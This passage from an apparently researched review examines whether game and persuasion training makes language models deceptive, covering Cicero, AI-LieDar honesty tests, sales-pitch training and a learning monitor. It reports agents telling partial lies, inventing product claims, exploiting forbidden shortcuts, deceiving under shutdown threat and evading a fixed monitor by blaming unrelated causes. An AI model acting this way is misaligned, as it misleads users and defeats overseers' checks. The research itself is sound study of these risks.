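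Another of the study's controls, which used no games, raised the average on Qwen3-4B-Base to 60.8, compared with 60.6 for SPIRAL. On two of the other three models, SPIRAL scored about one point higher than this control. On the third, the control raised the average from 43.1 to 53.7, while SPIRAL left it at 42.7 and lowered the MATH500 score from 40.0% to 31.6%. So SPIRAL's large gain on Qwen3-4B-Base appears in another study, but games aren't necessary for it, and on some models they don't help.

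Liu and colleagues' own experiments with maths training support the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning on maths problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average from 34.0 to 46.0, slightly more than the 10.5 points that games added to the same model. Training on games after maths added only another 1.9 points, and training on games before maths gave a final average of 46.5. Most of what the games taught therefore overlapped with what the maths problems taught. In SPIRAL's defence, its purpose was to avoid having to collect problems and answers, and it did so with nearly the same result as maths training. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the gain comes from learning to deceive.

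Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning can improve a base model even if the rewards are meaningless, because it strengthens habits the model already has. Liu and colleagues tried to test this by training a model against an opponent that moved at random, and the model's performance collapsed. They also trained models to play Kuhn Poker against fixed language models. The model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite averaged 33.4 on the eight tests, slightly below the untrained model's 34.0, and the one trained against Mistral Small 3 averaged 29.6. A model trained by self-play on the same game averaged 43.4, so the researchers conclude that an opponent that keeps improving is essential.

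These comparisons show that not every kind of game training raises scores. But playing a random opponent isn't the same as receiving random rewards, since sensible moves still win more often. A collapsed run also can't show what stable training with meaningless rewards would do. Against Gemini, the model won no games early on, so it had almost nothing to learn from. A better control would keep the games and self-play the same but assign wins at random.

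The experiment with Gemini also weakens the case that deception skills improve general reasoning. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5% during training, but its scores on the maths and science tests didn't improve.

Differences between models may explain some of the conflicting results. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains models on the results of searching ahead through possible moves. This training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate in games it hadn't practised from 15% to 45%. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the effect depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. With this reasoning switched off, the training helped with both new games and maths. The study concludes that transfer depends on the model and its settings, which would also fit SPIRAL's mixed results.

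### Hidden-role games remain a separate question

None of these experiments trained a model on Werewolf, Avalon or any other game with secret teams, so they can't show whether such training improves maths, science or coding. The hidden-role training by He and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues improved play in social games, which is a different result from improving general reasoning. Liu and colleagues similarly describe earlier Werewolf and Avalon agents as designed to win those games rather than to reason better elsewhere.

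Playing such games might improve general reasoning. Working out from two failed missions that Eve must be good is a small logic problem, and a model that learned to solve such problems might do better on others. But the agents trained by He and colleagues often just copied a teammate's accusation, which takes no logic, and their play became more mechanical with longer training. Training of that kind might lower test scores.

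A useful experiment would start with a model that already follows instructions, so that learning the format couldn't account for much of the gain. One copy would train on Werewolf, another on a game without secrets and a third on ordinary reasoning problems, all with the same compute. Each would need several runs, because the effect of practicing deception could easily be as small as the one or two points that separate Kuhn Poker from TicTacToe.

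## Does the training change how honest a model is?

Hidden-role games reward some players for deceiving others, so training on them might make a model less honest when it isn't playing. The most direct evidence comes from He and colleagues, who tested their trained model as an assistant with something to hide. It told fewer outright lies than before, but reinforcement learning made it conceal or blur the truth more often. Whether that is an improvement depends on what counts as honesty, which researchers had already disputed over Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent.

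### Cicero's promises

Cicero was the first AI agent to play Diplomacy at a human level, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). In 40 games of an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Cicero inferred the other players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations with them, planned its moves accordingly and then wrote messages to fit the plan. For example, if Cicero was playing France and planned to send a fleet to Portugal, it based its messages on that plan.

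The designers meant Cicero to be largely honest. This method helps in one respect, because any move Cicero promises should match its plan at that moment. If it later changes the plan, it breaks the promise without having lied.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, argue that Cicero did lie. They describe a game in which it made a commitment it never intended to keep, and another in which it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. It also posed as a human player with a girlfriend. The insincere commitment is the most serious charge, because Cicero was designed to base its messages on its planned moves, and that should have prevented it. A change of plan could explain the attack on Russia, and the design couldn't have prevented the lie about a girlfriend, which had nothing to do with moves. But a few selected games can't show how often Cicero did such things.

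*More Victories, Less Cooperation* found that people broke more commitments than Cicero did. It counts a commitment as broken if the promised move isn't among the player's final orders, so the count includes honest changes of mind and misses true statements meant to mislead. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Cicero never deceived anyone.

Cicero may also have had little to gain from lying. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, three of the seven players could send messages. The best form of communication earned players 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than random messages did, a difference within the margin of error. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero won mainly through tactics, so its record is weak evidence of whether an agent would stay honest in a game like Werewolf, where winning depends on persuasion.

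Whether an agent benefits from honesty also depends on the other players. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studied Diplomacy agents that could agree on joint plans. Agents that broke their agreements had an advantage over those that kept them, but the advantage was much smaller when the other agents punished them for it.

### Assistants with something to hide

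*AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests honesty in 60 invented scenarios outside games. A language model receives a goal, such as selling a product, and a fact that stands in the way, such as a known defect. The prompt includes a reason to lie, a reason not to, and a statement that the other person doesn't know the fact. Another language model plays that person, who wants a direct answer. In some scenarios lying would bring a material benefit, and in others it would protect a reputation or spare someone's feelings.

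A judge model then puts each conversation into one of three categories. Suppose a customer asks about a bag whose zip often breaks:

- **Truthful:** the agent says that the zip has a known fault.
- **Partial lie:** the agent conceals the fault or avoids the question, for instance by praising the bag's design.
- **Falsification:** the agent says that the bag has no known problems.

Su and colleagues compared the judge's labels with the majority view of three people on 120 conversations. The judge agreed with the majority 90% of the time in scenarios about material benefits, but only 75% of the time in scenarios about feelings.

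He and colleagues ran 290 such conversations with each version of their four-billion-parameter model. GPT-6-Luna played the other person and judged the results, so the percentages aren't comparable with those of Su and colleagues.

| | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |
| Partial lie | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
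| Falsification | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |

Imitation training made the model more truthful. Its replies became about half as long, and it named the problem more often. The model was trained on the winning turns of stronger models, so it may have learned their general way of answering rather than anything specific to the games.

Reinforcement learning then cut falsification by another 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7. But partial lies replaced the falsehoods, and the share of truthful conversations didn't change significantly. Counting only false statements would make the model look steadily more honest, because the share of conversations without a falsehood rose from 38% before training to 69% at the end.

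A score that counts only false statements can also rank models in the wrong order. In Su and colleagues' tests, Mixtral 8x7B was truthful in 35% of conversations and Llama 3 8B in only 10%. Llama would still score as more honest, because it made false statements in 15% of conversations, compared with 21% for Mixtral.

The shift to partial lies may still have meant that fewer customers were deceived. A customer who gets an evasive answer may become suspicious and ask again, while one who is told that the bag has no problems probably won't. AI-LieDar can't show whether this happened, because it labels what the agent says and not what the customer believes. Researchers could find out by asking the customer at the end of each conversation whether the bag has a fault.

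He and colleagues connect these results to the games, where hidden players also came to prefer accusations that nobody could disprove to lies that could be checked. The similarity is suggestive, but the study had no comparison model trained on a game without deception, and such a model might have changed in the same way. The trained model also took no action on about 4% of its turns, compared with 0.1% after imitation, so failures to answer may explain a small part of the rise in partial lies.

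### Training models to win over an audience

Models can learn to mislead without playing a game about deception. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers chose the one they preferred. The model then learned to imitate the winner. The table shows results from a second version of the training, in which the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. The advantage is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, in percentage points. GPT-4o judged which messages contained false or misleading claims.

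| Task and model | Advantage | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen3-8B | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen3-8B | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen3-8B | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. Most of the increases were small. The paper's abstract reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%. With one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that would be about three more misleading pitches. The abstract also pairs this rise with a sales gain from the other version of the training, and its election figures combine results from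 two models.

The large increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the rate nearly tripled. Llama's posts became more popular and less misleading, so winning over an audience doesn't always require false claims.

The readers saw only the messages, so false claims could help persuade them. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description didn't mention silicone. A simulated customer might like this detail and couldn't check it. People also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 56% of 925 comparisons, but this doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them.

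The silicone may also have been a careless invention rather than a deliberate lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses this problem by checking whether a model knows what a company owes before judging whether it deceives. Its training experiments rewarded some models for the outcome the company preferred and others for the honest one. The Llama models' knowledge remained fairly stable, so forgetting wouldn't explain a change in their behavior.

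Other studies also find that rewards for success can encourage deception:

- *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained bargaining agents by reinforcement learning. They became deceptive just from maximising their own gains, even though the training was designed to keep them close to the original model.
- In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents developed their own strategies for competitive bidding and drifted towards deception. Agents guided towards honesty could still win, but their strategies worked less well in new settings.
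- *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that models became less honest after training on their own responses that biased users had preferred.

Just telling a model that it can win or lose seems to have less effect. In *Lying to Win* (2026), three models with no special training for the game didn't deceive when told this, though a threat of shutdown made some of them deceive.

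### A monitor that learns alongside the agent

Simulated customers reward false claims because they can't see the facts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, try to remove this advantage with a second model that sees everything the agent did. Their "game" is a contest between these two models rather than a social game:

1. The agent carries out a task and earns a reward *R* based on what the user can see.
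2. A monitor reads the full record. It either accuses the agent of a particular deception, quoting evidence, or reports that it found none.
3. A verifier checks that the quotations are in the record and support the accusation. It gives the monitor a score *V*, which is positive for a confirmed accusation and negative for a false one.
4. The agent receives *R* − λ*V* if the verifier confirms the accusation, and *R* otherwise. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

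Suppose the agent can earn a reward of 1 by using a forbidden tool, a confirmed accusation has a score of 1, and the penalty weight λ is 1.2. If the monitor always catches the agent, cheating earns −0.2, which is less than the 0 for an honest failure. If the monitor catches it half the time, cheating earns 0.4 on average, which is more than honest work earns when it succeeds less than 40% of the time. The monitor therefore has to keep improving as the agent finds new ways to hide what it did.

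Li and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In role-play, the agent has a hidden motive or has made a mistake that only it knows about, and a user asks what happened. In the other two, it answers questions or shops online with access to forbidden shortcuts. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The fixed monitor works the same way as the learning one but doesn't learn.

| | Untrained | Rewarded for results only | Fixed monitor | Learning monitor |
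|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in role-play | 69.0% | 30.9% | 96.6% | 7.2% |
| Use of forbidden answers | 0.1% | 100.0% | 24.8% | 0.0% |
| Shopping success without shortcuts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 85.9% |

Training that rewarded only results taught the agent to look up the forbidden answers every time. Li and colleagues say such training raised deception to nearly 100% in all the tasks, but Qwen3-8B's rate in role-play fell by more than half. Rewarding success can therefore increase or reduce deception, depending on whether deception helps the agent succeed.

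Training with a monitor that doesn't learn can even make agents deceive more cleverly. In one such run, deception declined at first and then rose sharply. Agents learned to blame unrelated causes, or to admit a mistake but present a malicious motive as an innocent error. A developer who saw only the early decline would conclude that the monitor was working. A monitor that flagged only false statements could similarly push a model towards the partial lies that AI-LieDar found.

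The learning monitor's advantage varies between models. It reduced deception in role-play by 54 percentage points more than the best alternative method for Gemma-3-4B, but by only 11 to 13 points more for the two Qwen models. A weaker monitor with about three billion parameters also worked, leaving Qwen3-8B with a deception rate of 5.6%. The agents were tested on the kinds of tasks they trained on, so these results don't show that they would be honest on other kinds.

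Li and colleagues also prove that any stable outcome of their game is honest if the penalties are large enough and the verifier's errors are small enough. If a correct accusation scores *c* points, the verifier's expected score must always be within *c*/2 of the correct score. A correct report of no deception should score 0 and a false accusation −*c*, so larger errors could make the false accusation score higher. The researchers estimate an error of 0.18*c* for their main verifier, but this is twice its average rate of rejecting valid accusations (8.8%), and the proof depends on the worst case. A rare kind of deception that always fooled the verifier would break the guarantee without changing the average much.

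### Should agents train on deceptive play?

One argument for such training is that agents need practice against liars to recognise manipulation. Google DeepMind gives this as one of its reasons for including Werewolf in Game Arena. Results from He and colleagues for the majority side support the argument inside games, but nobody has yet shown that the practice helps outside them.

Games also provide a safe place to study lying. Mittal argues that researchers can't measure or reduce deceptive behaviour without first eliciting it. This is a good reason to let models play Werewolf, but a weaker reason to train them to win, since current models already deceive when their role requires it. Training is more useful when researchers need a deceptive agent to test a remedy on. Li and colleagues, for example, began with agents that had learned to cheat for rewards and then tried to make them honest.

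The main argument against training models on deceptive play is that it could make them better liars. Results from He and colleagues are fairly reassuring, because their model's gains as a hidden player disappeared against a new opponent. But the results also suggest that deception may transfer only if the training opponents are more varied, so varying them, an obvious way to improve the training, could also make it more dangerous. Deceptive skill can also spread without any change to a model. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote plain-language strategy notes while playing Mittal's game, and Mittal warns that the same method could produce deceptive prompts for use outside games.

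A second concern is that agents will carry the habit of deceiving into ordinary work. The AI-LieDar results are the only direct test of this after hidden-role training, and they are mixed and come from one small model. The studies of sales and bargaining show that rewards for success can encourage deception, but researchers trained and tested those models on the same kind of task. He and colleagues advise anyone who trains social agents on outcomes to monitor how the agents' deception changes both in and out of games.

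Developers can train a model to detect lies without also training it to tell them, though both sides of this argument tend to treat the two skills together. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* trained villagers against fixed werewolves, and Saad and colleagues' Avalon detectors learned from finished games without playing. But training only the majority side doesn't guarantee honesty, since Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates invented evidence to get impostors voted out.

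A direct test would be to train one copy of a model only on the hidden side, another only on the majority side and a third on a game without secrets. All three would then take AI-LieDar, with a final question about what the customer believes. If only the first copy concealed more, developers could train models in detection without also training them to lie.
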